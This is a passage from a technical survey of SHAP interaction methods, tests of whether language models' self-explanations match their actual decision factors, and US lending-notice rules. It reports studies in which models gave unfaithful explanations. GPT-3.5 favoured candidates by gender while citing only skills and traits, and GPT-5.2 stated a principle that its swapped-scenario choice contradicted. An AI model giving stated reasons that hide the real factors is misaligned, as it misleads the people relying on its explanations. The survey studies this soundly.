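However, the planted formula describes the data, while the explanation describes a model fitted to the data, whose interactions may differ from the formula's. If a lender fits an additive model to data with interactions, the model has none, and an explanation that reports none is correct. A flexible model can also learn interactions from noise, so when a method reports a pair that isn't in the formula, the method may be wrong or the model may have learned that pair. Running the method on the formula itself, and then on models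 fitted to data from the formula, helps distinguish these two cases.

### False interactions from the H-statistic

Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, used a test function that Jerome Friedman published in 1991:

y = 10 sin(π·x1·x2) + 20(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5 + noise

Greenwell and colleagues fitted boosted trees to simulated data with ten independent features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The last five features have no effect on y, and the only interaction is between x1 and x2. They first computed Friedman's H-statistic, which divides a pair's interaction by the pair's total effect. The highest-ranked pairs were x8 with x9 and x7 with x10, none of which affect y. They also proposed an alternative measure, based on how much one feature's partial dependence varies as the other feature changes, which ranked x1 and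 x2 first.

This happens mostly because H² divides by the total effect, which shrinks the scores of pairs with strong main effects and inflates those of pairs without any. H² for the real pair is only about 0.16, even when computed directly from the formula without fitting a model.

In *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021) repeated the test on Friedman's function and again found strong false interactions among the unused features. Using only the numerator of H² removed most of them. On that measure, the real interaction is typically about 1.3 units, in an output with a standard deviation of about 5, so it is easy to detect. But a false interaction still appeared when the features were correlated. Inglis and colleagues also warn that some learning methods flatten the curves for single features, which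 makes part of a main effect look like an interaction.

Later experiments support this correction. Gao and Sun ranked feature pairs in the same boosted-tree models with and without the denominator. The top 15 pairs included 48% of the real interactions with the denominator and 88% without it. Both rankings used the same models and partial dependence functions, so the poor result came mainly from the division. Ranking by SHAP interaction values for trees captured 87%.

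A permutation test can also guard against false interactions. Herbinger and colleagues tried one on simulated datasets of 500 cases in which a correlated feature could easily appear to interact. The test wrongly selected that feature no more than 5% of the time, the error rate they had set.

### Finding pairs in fitted models

Oh ran every synthetic experiment on both the formulas themselves and fitted models. The eight formulas, each with eight features, included an additive one, XOR and x1 + x2 + 5·x3·x4. For each formula, Oh trained a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network on 3,000 noisy cases, explained 20 test cases, and repeated this with five random seeds.

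If a formula has k interacting pairs, the precision score is the share of the k highest-scoring pairs that actually interact. The table gives averages over the seven formulas with interactions.

| What the method explains | Oh's pair test | k-SII | SHAP interaction values for trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | not applicable |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Boosted trees | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
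| Neural network | 0.86 | 0.95 | not applicable |

All the methods that could run on the formulas were almost perfect on them, so the errors appear only after fitting. Some of these errors come from the fitted models rather than the explanations. If a model has no term that joins two features, Oh's pair test gives exactly zero for every background case, so sampling noise cannot produce a false positive. But for models fitted to the additive formula, the largest pair scores were 2% to 7% of the output's standard deviation. The test had correctly detected small interactions that these models had learned but that were not in the formula.

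A real interaction can also be close to zero for a particular input. For the term 5·x3·x4, its expected size is 5(x3 − 0.5)(x4 − 0.5), which is zero when x3 is 0.5. Any small interaction the model learned from noise will then rank higher, which lowers the precision score. Oh attributes most of the gap between the pair test and k-SII to noise from using 200 background cases, mainly in formulas with several interactions. When Oh averaged the scores over test cases, all three methods ranked the real pairs first for every formula and model. The H-statistic did so for the formulas and random forests, but its precision was 0.54 for boosted trees and 0.15 for neural networks.

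In a larger test, Oh hid five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 features. The fast first stage kept all ten relevant features every time, but the second stage identified only 61–77% of the pairs, somewhat fewer than the dedicated interaction indices did. Oh recommends k-SII for finding which pairs interact and offers the new method for describing how a feature acts.

### Amplified, redundant, gated or reversed

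Oh's labels compare a feature's average effect when the other features have background values (the standalone effect) with its average effect when they have their actual values (the in-context effect):

- Inactive: both effects are below a threshold, by default 10% of the output's standard deviation.
- Standalone: the two effects are about equal.
- Reversed: the effects have opposite signs.
- Amplified: the effect is larger in context.
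- Redundant: the effect is smaller in context, and the other features produce at least half of the lost effect without this one.
- Gated: the effect is smaller in context, but the other features do not make up for it.

The table applies the rules to feature a, assuming that the background contains all four combinations of a and b equally often.

| Model | Input (a, b) | Standalone effect of a | In-context effect of a | Effect of b without a | SHAP value of a | Label for a |
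|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Standalone |
| a AND b | (1, 1) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | Amplified |
| a OR b | (1, 1) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | Redundant |
| a AND b | (1, 0) | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/8 | Gated |
| 2a − 3ab | (1, 1) | 1/4 | −1/2 | −3/4 | −1/8 | Reversed |

In the redundant and gated cases, *a* has the same SHAP value, 1/8, and the same interaction with *b*. Only the effect of *b* when *a* is absent distinguishes the two cases.

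To test the labels, Oh fitted models to formulas whose logic made the right label clear. The labels were correct in 86–88% of cases. Accuracy was at least 97% for amplified, reversed and standalone features, but only 76% for gated and 74% for redundant ones. A simpler rule that used only k-SII's main effect and pair score got every gated and redundant case wrong. This result is a little unfair to the rule, because it had no way to choose between the two labels, and guessing would have got some right. When Oh applied the full labelling rules to k-SII scores, accuracy was 84–91%, so the labels can be added to an existing interaction index, as Oh acknowledges.

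Oh also reports that labels on fitted models agreed with "the generating logic" in 95% of cases. The reference labels came from applying the same rules to the formula, so this shows that fitting a model rarely changes the labels, not that the labels are correct. Agreement rose from 60–70% with an inactivity threshold of 1% of the output's standard deviation to 97% with a threshold of 20%. Some of that increase is automatic, because a high enough threshold would label every feature inactive and produce perfect agreement.

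### Equal SHAP values on real data

The finding that 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels comes from four of Oh's eight real datasets: medical insurance, wine quality, California house prices and bicycle rentals. Each entry was one feature in one prediction. Of 3,360 entries, Oh kept the 812 that had a confident label other than "inactive", then paired those from the same dataset whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%.

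For comparison, the label counts imply that two entries picked at random from the 812 would have different labels about two-thirds of the time. Equal SHAP values are therefore little evidence that two features act in the same way. A classifier that predicted the label from the SHAP value alone was right 37% of the time, less often than if it had always chosen the most common label (47%). Adding main effects, interaction effects and the SHAP values of the other features raised accuracy to 78%. The comparison shows that SHAP values omit what the labels describe, but it does not show that each label is right, because nobody planted an answer in these datasets.

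In the insurance model, smoking had a standalone effect of about +$18,800 on predicted annual charges for smokers in Oh's sample. Its interaction with body-mass index is positive at 30 or more (the usual threshold for obesity) and negative below that. Adding the interaction gives an in-context effect of roughly $26,000 for obese smokers and $10,000 for the others. Where the interaction is negative, smoking still raises the prediction, but by less.

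Body-mass index and smoking had the strongest interaction in the model, averaging $3,464, against $899 for the next pair. As a check, Oh switched each person's smoking status and found a correlation of 0.96 between the resulting change and the in-context effect. But the two calculations are nearly the same, because smoking has only two values, so replacing it with a background value either switches it or leaves it alone. Other analysts of this dataset commonly include an interaction between obesity and smoking in their models, which supports the finding somewhat better.

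### Correlation changes the recovered interaction

Most of Oh's formulas had independent features. In *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) varied the correlation between features while keeping the formula fixed. They studied survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death. They explained the log-hazard, the logarithm of the event's rate at a given moment among those who have not yet had it.

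Langbein and colleagues wrote ten formulas with three normally distributed features, set the correlation between every pair of features to 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9, and computed order-2 k-SII scores with marginal removal. They always explained the same input, x1 = −1.27, x2 = 2.42 and x3 = −0.64. They computed the scores directly from the formulas, so model fitting can't have caused any changes in them. The first three columns of scores below are from a formula with an x1·x3 term, and the last is from a different one with an x1·x2 term.

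| Correlation | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x3 | Interaction of x1 and x3 | Interaction of x1 and x2 (second formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.53 | 0.37 | −0.72 | 1.48 |
| 0.2 | −0.40 | 0.53 | −0.85 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | −0.06 | 0.80 | −1.17 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.23 | −1.59 | 1.11 |

The formula and the input are the same in every row, but as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, the first interaction more than doubles, the second shrinks by a quarter, and the main effect of x1 changes sign.

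The cause is the reference prediction. For a term c·x1·x3 whose features have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the average of x1·x3 over the background data is ρ. Under marginal removal, the interaction is c(x1·x3 + ρ), and the term adds −cρ to each feature's main effect. For this input, x1·x3 is positive, so a positive correlation makes the interaction larger. In the second formula, x1·x2 is negative, so the correlation partly cancels it. (The paper lists c as 0.2 for the first formula, but the results fit a value of about −0.9.)

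Langbein and colleagues describe some of these shifts as misattribution of an interaction to main effects. That seems too harsh, because the scores are exactly right as comparisons with the average prediction, which has changed. But the shifts do mean that a planted coefficient is the right answer for a pair score only if the features are independent. If they are dependent, scoring a method against the coefficient would wrongly penalize the method.

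When the formulas had no interactions, marginal removal did not create any, and the pair scores stayed within 0.01 of zero at every correlation. In a separate simulation, where x3 had no effect on the log-hazard but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1, conditional removal produced interactions that were not in the formula.

These simulations don't show what a model would learn from correlated data. Oh fitted models to one formula with correlated features. Conditional sampling recovered the real pair less accurately than marginal sampling, with a precision of 0.79 for random forests and 0.84 for boosted trees.

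### Features inside a language model

Researchers rarely have a formula to check SHAP values against inside a neural network, but they can change an internal feature and measure the effect. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers use these features because they are often easier to interpret than single neurons, and many respond to one recognisable topic or kind of word.

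The language model was GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, and the autoencoder had 32,768 features at the model's seventh layer. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes, small classifiers that predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive. One was a logistic regression with 76% accuracy, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 of the features and had 74% accuracy. The researchers explained both probes with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method.

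They measured causal effects by intervening on GPT-2 itself, either setting a feature to zero (ablation) or adding a fixed amount to it (steering). After each change, they measured how strongly GPT-2 favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives rank correlations for the neural-network probe, with steering at the last word position.

| Comparison across 116 features | Rank correlation |
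|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and the gradient method | 0.80 |
| SHAP and Integrated Gradients | 0.62 |
| SHAP and the gradient method | 0.42 |
| SHAP and the size of GPT-2's response | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients and the size of GPT-2's response | 0.28 |
| SHAP and the direction of GPT-2's response | −0.16 (not significant) |

The methods agree with one another much better than any of them agrees with the measured effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness, because they can agree by making the same simplification. For 2a + 3b + 4ab at a = b = 1, with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both assign 4 to a and 5 to b, and neither shows the interaction separately. For the logistic regression probe, the three methods are algebraically identical, so they would agree perfectly whatever GPT-2 did with the features. Xie and Al-Moubayed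 count four of the eight tests on this probe as statistically significant, but three of those four are the same correlation reported once for each method.

The low correlations with GPT-2's responses are harder to interpret, because SHAP explained the probes while the interventions measured the language model. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to find out whether the features matter to GPT-2 itself. But a probe may use a feature that doesn't affect GPT-2's choice of next word, so SHAP could be faithful to the probe and still fail the test. Measuring the probe's own response to the same interventions would distinguish this case from one where SHAP explains the probe badly. For the logistic regression probe, setting an active feature to zero changes the log-odds by the feature's weight times its activation, which is close to its SHAP value when the feature's background average is small.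 The low correlation for that probe is therefore more likely due to a difference between the probe and GPT-2 than to a difference between SHAP and the probe.

The result for direction also has a statistical cause. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For the logistic regression, this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activation in those sentences and its mean activation in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from random splits of the same data, so the expected difference is zero. The sign of the average is therefore mostly chance and could hardly have predicted direction. The probe's raw weights did better, with a correlation of 0.41. SHAP values for individual sentences also did better than the averages, but among features active in the sentence, their correlations with direction were only 0.14 for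 the logistic regression and 0.09 for the neural network.

In a final experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that the cause of the change in sentiment was known. They either added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence. They then checked whether attributions ranked the features that had changed above randomly chosen ones. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a changed feature outranks a random one, so 0.5 is chance. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, even though GPT-2's preference between the two test words moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions.

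Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attributions detect the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence, but there may be a simpler reason for their result. SHAP values averaged over 2,000 other sentences, which don't depend on the edited sentence, also scored 0.792 for insertions and only 0.509 for deletions. These averages were the same in both tests, so the drop must come from differences in which features the edits changed or in which sentences and random features were compared. The inserted clause always came at the end of the sentence, where the experiment read the activations, while a deleted word could be anywhere. Inserting and deleting the same word at the same position would be a fairer comparison.

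## Checking language models' explanations against their SHAP values

A self-explanation is a language model's statement of why it gave an answer. Getting one takes one extra question, and it can describe things that a list of SHAP values can't, such as "the late payments mattered because the income was low". But the model generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the stated reasons may not be the ones that determined the answer. Several groups have therefore compared self-explanations with SHAP values, although either can be wrong when the two disagree.

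### From an explanation to a score

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Choose the units to mask. These can be words, sentences or, if the prompt describes a case as a list, whole features. The instructions and answer options stay in place.
2. Compute SHAP values for the answer. The value function is usually the probability of the answer that the model originally gave. Masked units become blanks or take values from other cases.
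3. Extract the explanation's claims: which features it names, whether each one raised or lowered the probability, and which mattered most. A person or a second language model can do this.
4. Compare the claims with the SHAP values by features, signs or ranks.

Suppose a model estimates a 38% chance that an applicant will repay a loan, compared with an average of 50%. Its explanation is "The loan is large and there are late payments, although the steady job helps."

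| Feature | SHAP value | Claim in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | −0.20 | Lowers the chance, named second |
| Income | +0.12 | None |
| Loan amount | −0.05 | Lowers the chance, named first |
| Years in job | +0.01 | Raises the chance, named third |

The explanation names two of the three features with the largest SHAP values, so it scores 67% on features. All three of its signs are right, so it scores 100% on signs. If the order of mention counts as a ranking, two of the three pairs are in the right order, which gives a rank correlation of 1/3. The most serious fault is the omission of income, which only the first comparison detects. None of the three comparisons can check a claim about a combination of features, because there is no SHAP value for a combination.

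Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and that asking for an explanation can change the answer. The analyst should therefore use the same prompt for the SHAP runs as for the original answer, and repeat the runs. Masking can also make a model refuse to answer or fall back on general knowledge.

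Herrewijnen and colleagues add that an explanation is unfaithful if masking the features it cites leaves the prediction unchanged. This criterion is too strict for an explanation that cites one of two redundant features, as in the OR model.

### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, avoid having to extract claims. Their measure, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP twice, once for the answer and once for the words of the explanation, and checks whether both draw on the same parts of the input. For each input token j (a word or part of a word), the contribution ratio is

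r(j) = φ(j) / [ sum over all input tokens i of |φ(i)| ]

Dividing the SHAP values by their total lets CC-SHAP compare an answer that has large values with an explanation that has small ones. An explanation has many tokens, so CC-SHAP computes the ratios for each token and averages them across tokens. The score is the cosine similarity between the answer's ratios and the explanation's average ratios, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

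For example, suppose a model calls a film review negative, and the SHAP values are 0.30 for "dull", 0.10 for "plot" and −0.10 for "charming". The ratios are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. If the explanation's averages are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.45, because the explanation relies mostly on "plot" and the answer on "dull". (The published formula averages absolute values. Applying it to both sides would rule out negative scores, but many of the reported scores are negative, so at least one side must have kept its signs.)

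Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models, GPT-2 plus base and chat-tuned versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon in various sizes. They used 100 examples from each of five tasks. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, chat tuning raised the average score from −0.11 to 0.13 for the smaller Llama 2, from −0.08 to 0.15 for the larger one and from −0.08 to 0.18 for Mistral. The Falcon models showed no clear pattern, and scores did not vary clearly with model size.

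Most scores were low, with averages ranging from −0.21 to 0.35 across the three tasks in the main results. The highest average came from GPT-2 on a two-choice task where its accuracy was 49%, about the same as guessing. A model can therefore score high without being able to do the task.

The study also ran earlier faithfulness tests on the same models and data, and their results varied widely. For the smaller Llama 2 on the sentence task, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. CC-SHAP agreed most often with a test that inserts words into the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions those words.

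Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency and not faithfulness. A model could produce its answer and its explanation by different internal processes that happen to respond to the same words. In their view, similar contributions are necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

It is doubtful that they are even necessary. The explanation "the applicant's age played no part" has to draw on the age in the prompt, even though the answer may have rightly ignored it. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, similarly object that tests of this kind never assess the text of the explanation. "Dull counts against the film" and "dull counts in its favour" could draw on the same words to the same degree.

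CC-SHAP also misses interactions, because it compares SHAP values. Suppose the answer depends on the AND of two words, and the explanation depends on their OR. Each word's ratio is 1/2 in both cases, so the score is 1, the maximum.

### Training models to be consistent

CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, which is too slow for large datasets. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) scaled up the idea by replacing SHAP with two attribution methods that need less compute, LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly masked inputs. They compared more than 85,000 answers with 428,000 explanations, using two Llama models from 2024 and four sets of multiple-choice questions.

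The models wrote five explanations for each answer. For the larger model on a set of common-sense questions, using LIME, the rank correlation between the answer's attributions and the explanation's averaged 0.05 for the worst of the five and 0.32 for the best. Cosine similarity barely differed between them, at 0.077 and 0.087. Admoni and colleagues therefore prefer rank correlation, but some of its wider gap must be noise, since the best of five noisy scores is always higher than the worst. Neither measure was reliably higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

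They then trained the models on pairs of explanations, with the most consistent of the five as the preferred example and the least consistent as the rejected one. The larger model's average rank correlation on the common-sense questions rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and its accuracy hardly changed. Training only on the preferred explanations lowered the correlation to 0.11, so the contrast between good and bad examples seems to matter.

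The gains carried over to other question sets but mostly not to other attribution methods, including KernelSHAP. Admoni and colleagues argue that training didn't exploit a quirk of LIME, because cosine similarity also improved even though training didn't target it. But they computed cosine similarity and the targeted measure from the same LIME scores, so a quirk could have raised both.

The two attribution methods also ranked the explanations differently. They ranked the same explanation first about 20% of the time and agreed on about 60% of the top three. Two random rankings of five explanations would give the same figures, although the paper calls this moderate agreement. A model trained to look consistent under LIME may therefore look no more consistent under SHAP.

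### Stated directions in financial tasks

Two 2025 studies by the same six researchers compare models' explicit claims with SHAP values. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four language models predict company bankruptcies, loan repayments and whether financial licences would expire. The models received each case as a list of features and returned a probability. In a separate prompt, the researchers gave only the name of a feature and asked whether its impact would be positive, neutral or negative.

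To get each feature's SHAP direction, the researchers computed SHAP values for 250 cases per task and correlated them with the feature's values. They counted correlations above 0.1 as positive, those below −0.1 as negative, and anything in between as neutral. The table shows how many features matched when the prompt also asked for a short rationale.

| Model | Bankruptcy (20 features) | Loan repayment (12) | Licence expiry (15) | Average of the three rates |
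|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 13 | 8 | 6 | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 7 | 8 | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 7 | 5 | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 | 3 | 5 | 29.4% |

Random guessing among three labels would match 33% of the time. Gemma's 27 matches out of 47 are clearly better than that, although the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Qwen did no better than chance. A model could beat 33% without knowing anything about itself. For example, if most features in a task had a positive direction, it could always answer "positive". AlMarri and colleagues recommend agreement measures that correct for this.

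The prompts asked about features in general, not particular cases, so they tested whether a model could predict its own average behaviour from a feature's name. AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models relied on associations with words such as "cash" and "profit", which is plausible because the prompt contained little else. A model that fails this test might still explain a single decision correctly.

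The word "positive" in the question was also ambiguous. It was supposed to mean that the feature raises the probability of the positive class, which in the bankruptcy task is bankruptcy. But it could also mean that the feature is good for the company or useful for the classification. A model that called cash "positive" because cash is good for a company would be marked wrong, even if its predictions used cash sensibly.

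The correlation threshold can also label a feature neutral when it affects the prediction. In XOR, each feature's SHAP values are uncorrelated with the feature itself, so the study's method would label both features neutral. A language model that answered "neutral" would be marked correct despite missing the interaction, and no available label would correctly describe the features' effect. The same can happen to a feature whose effect rises and then falls.

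A feature with almost no effect can be classified as positive. In 10a + 0.001b, the SHAP values of b correlate perfectly with b, although "neutral" would be the sensible description. The neutral range is also fairly narrow relative to the noise, so with 250 cases, about 11% of features with no true correlation would fall outside it by chance.

The SHAP values were rough estimates, computed from four random feature orders with five cluster centres as background data. Four orders are plenty for an additive model but may be too few for one with high-order interactions, and using cluster centres can shift SHAP values substantially. The disagreement in the table therefore reflects wrong explanations, an ambiguous question and unreliable SHAP estimates, in unknown proportions.

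Raising and lowering each feature in every case would test direction directly, with fewer model runs than SHAP. It would take 10,500 runs for 250 cases with 21 features. By the study's count, SHAP took about 440 per case, or 110,000 in total. The direct test would also show how often the direction reverses, which the correlation does not show.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) improves on one part of the design by asking three models for a probability and a brief explanation for each loan, which gave statements about individual cases to compare with SHAP values. It reports that the self-explanations often failed to match those values. But the two studies used the same SHAP settings and took their loan data from the same public file, so this is only partly independent evidence. Both also used small models from 2024, with 3 to 9 billion parameters,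 and their results may not hold for current frontier models.

Another way to reduce ambiguity is to ask for numerical scores. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had three language models decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops, and score each feature's contribution to the decision. Across ten datasets, the scores were often unstable from one prompt to another and only weakly faithful. Attribution methods that run the model on altered records did much better. These methods had some advantage, because the faithfulness test also masks features and measures the effect.

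Teofili and colleagues' hybrid method, Ellmer, still uses the weak self-explanations. It first tests the features that the model names, which reduces the computation needed for attribution up to tenfold with similar quality.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Other researchers test self-explanations without SHAP. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. The observer is another language model. It sees the original question and answer, then a related question, and predicts the new answer once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

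normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10/30, or 33%.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were frontier models at the start of 2026. The 7,000 question pairs came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each pair was two cases from the data that differed in at most two features. Using cases from the data avoids the impossible inputs that SHAP often creates. Five observer models made the predictions.

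Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. Gains also varied by dataset, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. They fell short of 100% partly because models answered the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, this randomness limited the possible gain to 78%, and the actual gain was 36%.

In 5–15% of cases, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and said its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

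Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better for every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage looks real but small, because the substitutes produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Another capable model could apparently supply most of a self-explanation's value from the question and answer alone.

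This test measures something people want from an explanation, and it needs no attribution scores. Since two features may change at once, an observer can use a claim about an interaction. But the result is an average over many pairs, so it doesn't show whether any particular claim is true. The models also had no obvious reason to hide anything in these tasks.

### Generating inputs that fit the explanation

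Nguyen and colleagues test whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the answer. The model answers a question and explains its answer. It then generates other inputs that could have the same explanation, and answers those in a separate step. If the explanation is sufficient, the new answers should have the same distribution as the original answer. Their measure, SCSuff, works on free text and doesn't require a list of suspected biases.

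They prove that an explanation may be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another if the model's output can vary among inputs with that explanation. In the AND model at a = b = 1, for example, the explanation "because a is 1" is sufficient if b is 1 in every input that might occur, but not if b is often 0. The choice of distribution is like the choice of removal rule in SHAP. SCSuff takes the distribution from the model itself. This should favour the model, because the alternative inputs reflect its own assumptions.

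Even so, explanations were generally insufficient, and the scores had little relation to model size or accuracy. SCSuff can detect when an explanation mentions *a* but omits *b*, because *b* will vary in the generated inputs. It will miss the omission if the model always generates *a* and *b* together.

A high score doesn't make an explanation informative either. The explanation "because the review is negative" would lead the model to generate negative reviews and label them negative, but it doesn't identify what in the original review mattered.

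### Changing one concept at a time

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compare what explanations mention with what changes the answer. They use concepts, such as a patient's age or two people's incomes, because explanations rarely refer to single words. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them removed or altered. The method then calculates two numbers for each concept:

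- The causal effect is the average difference between the answer probabilities before and after the change, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.
- The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between these numbers across concepts. Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical exams, with 50 responses to each version of a question. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 on stereotypes and 0.50 on medicine, GPT-4o 0.56 and 0.34, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and 0.30. The ranking of the models is uncertain because the scores are imprecise (the range for GPT-3.5 on stereotypes is 0.42 to 1.00).

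The individual cases are more informative than the scores. GPT-3.5 was asked to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

A self-explanation can also describe a change to the input that would alter the answer, which can be checked by running the model once on the changed input. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models usually proposed changes that worked but were much larger than necessary. When prompted for the smallest change that would work, they typically proposed one too small to alter the answer.

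Changing one concept at a time can miss the effect of redundant concepts, just as deleting one feature can miss the effect of redundant features. An explanation that cites those concepts then looks unfaithful. This may have happened with one of the medical questions about a patient who collapsed during sports practice. The question describes her as anorexic and mentions that she denies being underweight and refuses hospital meals. None of the three concepts reported for GPT-4o, which include her refusal of treatment, had an effect above 0.04. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail for correlated concepts and suggest changing several at once.

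### Testing "A mattered because of B"

One of the stereotype questions shows what a joint change could add. A rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The question is which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined. In its explanations, it always cited the men's tasks and never their wealth, but changing the wealth information had a large effect (0.64) and changing the tasks had almost none (0.03).

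In the one-at-a-time test, the tasks appeared not to matter. But when the researchers removed the wealth information, GPT-4o frequently picked the man who had asked for help. So the tasks probably do matter, but only when the question doesn't mention wealth. Matton and colleagues attribute the change to safety training, which teaches models to avoid answers that could be prejudiced. To confirm that the wealth information stops the tasks from affecting the answer, someone would have to remove both. If GPT-4o then went back to "undetermined", the tasks must have led it to pick the man.

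SHAP would detect part of this. Suppose the probability of picking that man is 0.6 in the version with only the tasks and 0 in the other three. The SHAP values are then +0.3 for the tasks and −0.3 for wealth, so SHAP detects an effect that removing only the tasks would miss. But a reader could mistake the two values for separate effects that happen to cancel.

The same four versions can test a claim such as "the late payments mattered because the income was low". Let A be the late payments, B the low income, and P the model's probability of rejecting the applicant. The analyst runs the original case, a version with no late payments, a version with a higher income, and a version with both changes, and calculates

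effect of A with B = P(original) − P(A changed)

effect of A without B = P(B changed) − P(both changed)

If the claim is right, the first effect is clearly positive and the second is close to zero. The second-order difference is the first effect minus the second. The table gives the results for three simple models, each with SHAP values of 1/2 for both A and B.

| Model | Original | A changed | B changed | Both changed | Claim that fits |
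|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | "A mattered because of B" |
| (A + B)/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | "A and B each added to the risk" |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | "Either A or B would have been enough" |

In the AND model, "B mattered because of A" fits equally well, because the interaction has no direction. The claim could also mean that the low income caused the late payments, but no experiment on the model can test that because it concerns the applicant's life.

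The analyst should choose the scale in advance, because an interaction in probabilities can disappear in log-odds. Trying several replacement values and wordings also helps, since one odd sentence can change an answer for unrelated reasons. If the explanation names A but not the feature it interacts with, a search method such as SPEX can find candidates for B.

Many commercial models return text without probabilities, so each P has to be estimated from repeated runs. The second-order difference combines four of these estimates. With 50 runs per version, its 95% margin of error can be as large as 0.28, and reducing it to 0.10 takes about 385 runs per version.

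A control helps rule out the editing itself as the cause. The analyst repeats the test, changing an unrelated feature C, such as the applicant's preferred contact method, instead of B. Changing C should not alter the effect of late payments. If that effect also vanishes when C changes, the model is probably reacting to the rewritten prompt, and the result for income is no longer evidence for the claim.

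## SHAP explanations in lending and medicine

A US lender that refuses a credit application has to give the applicant its main reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. If a model made the decision, the lender has to get those reasons from the model. In medicine, researchers have used Shapley values to judge which eligibility rules a clinical trial could drop. People act on the explanation in both cases, so even correctly computed SHAP values can lead to a bad decision.

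### What lenders must tell refused applicants

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from Regulation B, which implements it. Lawyers call the letter an adverse action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, explains the requirements in an official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*:

- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
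- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

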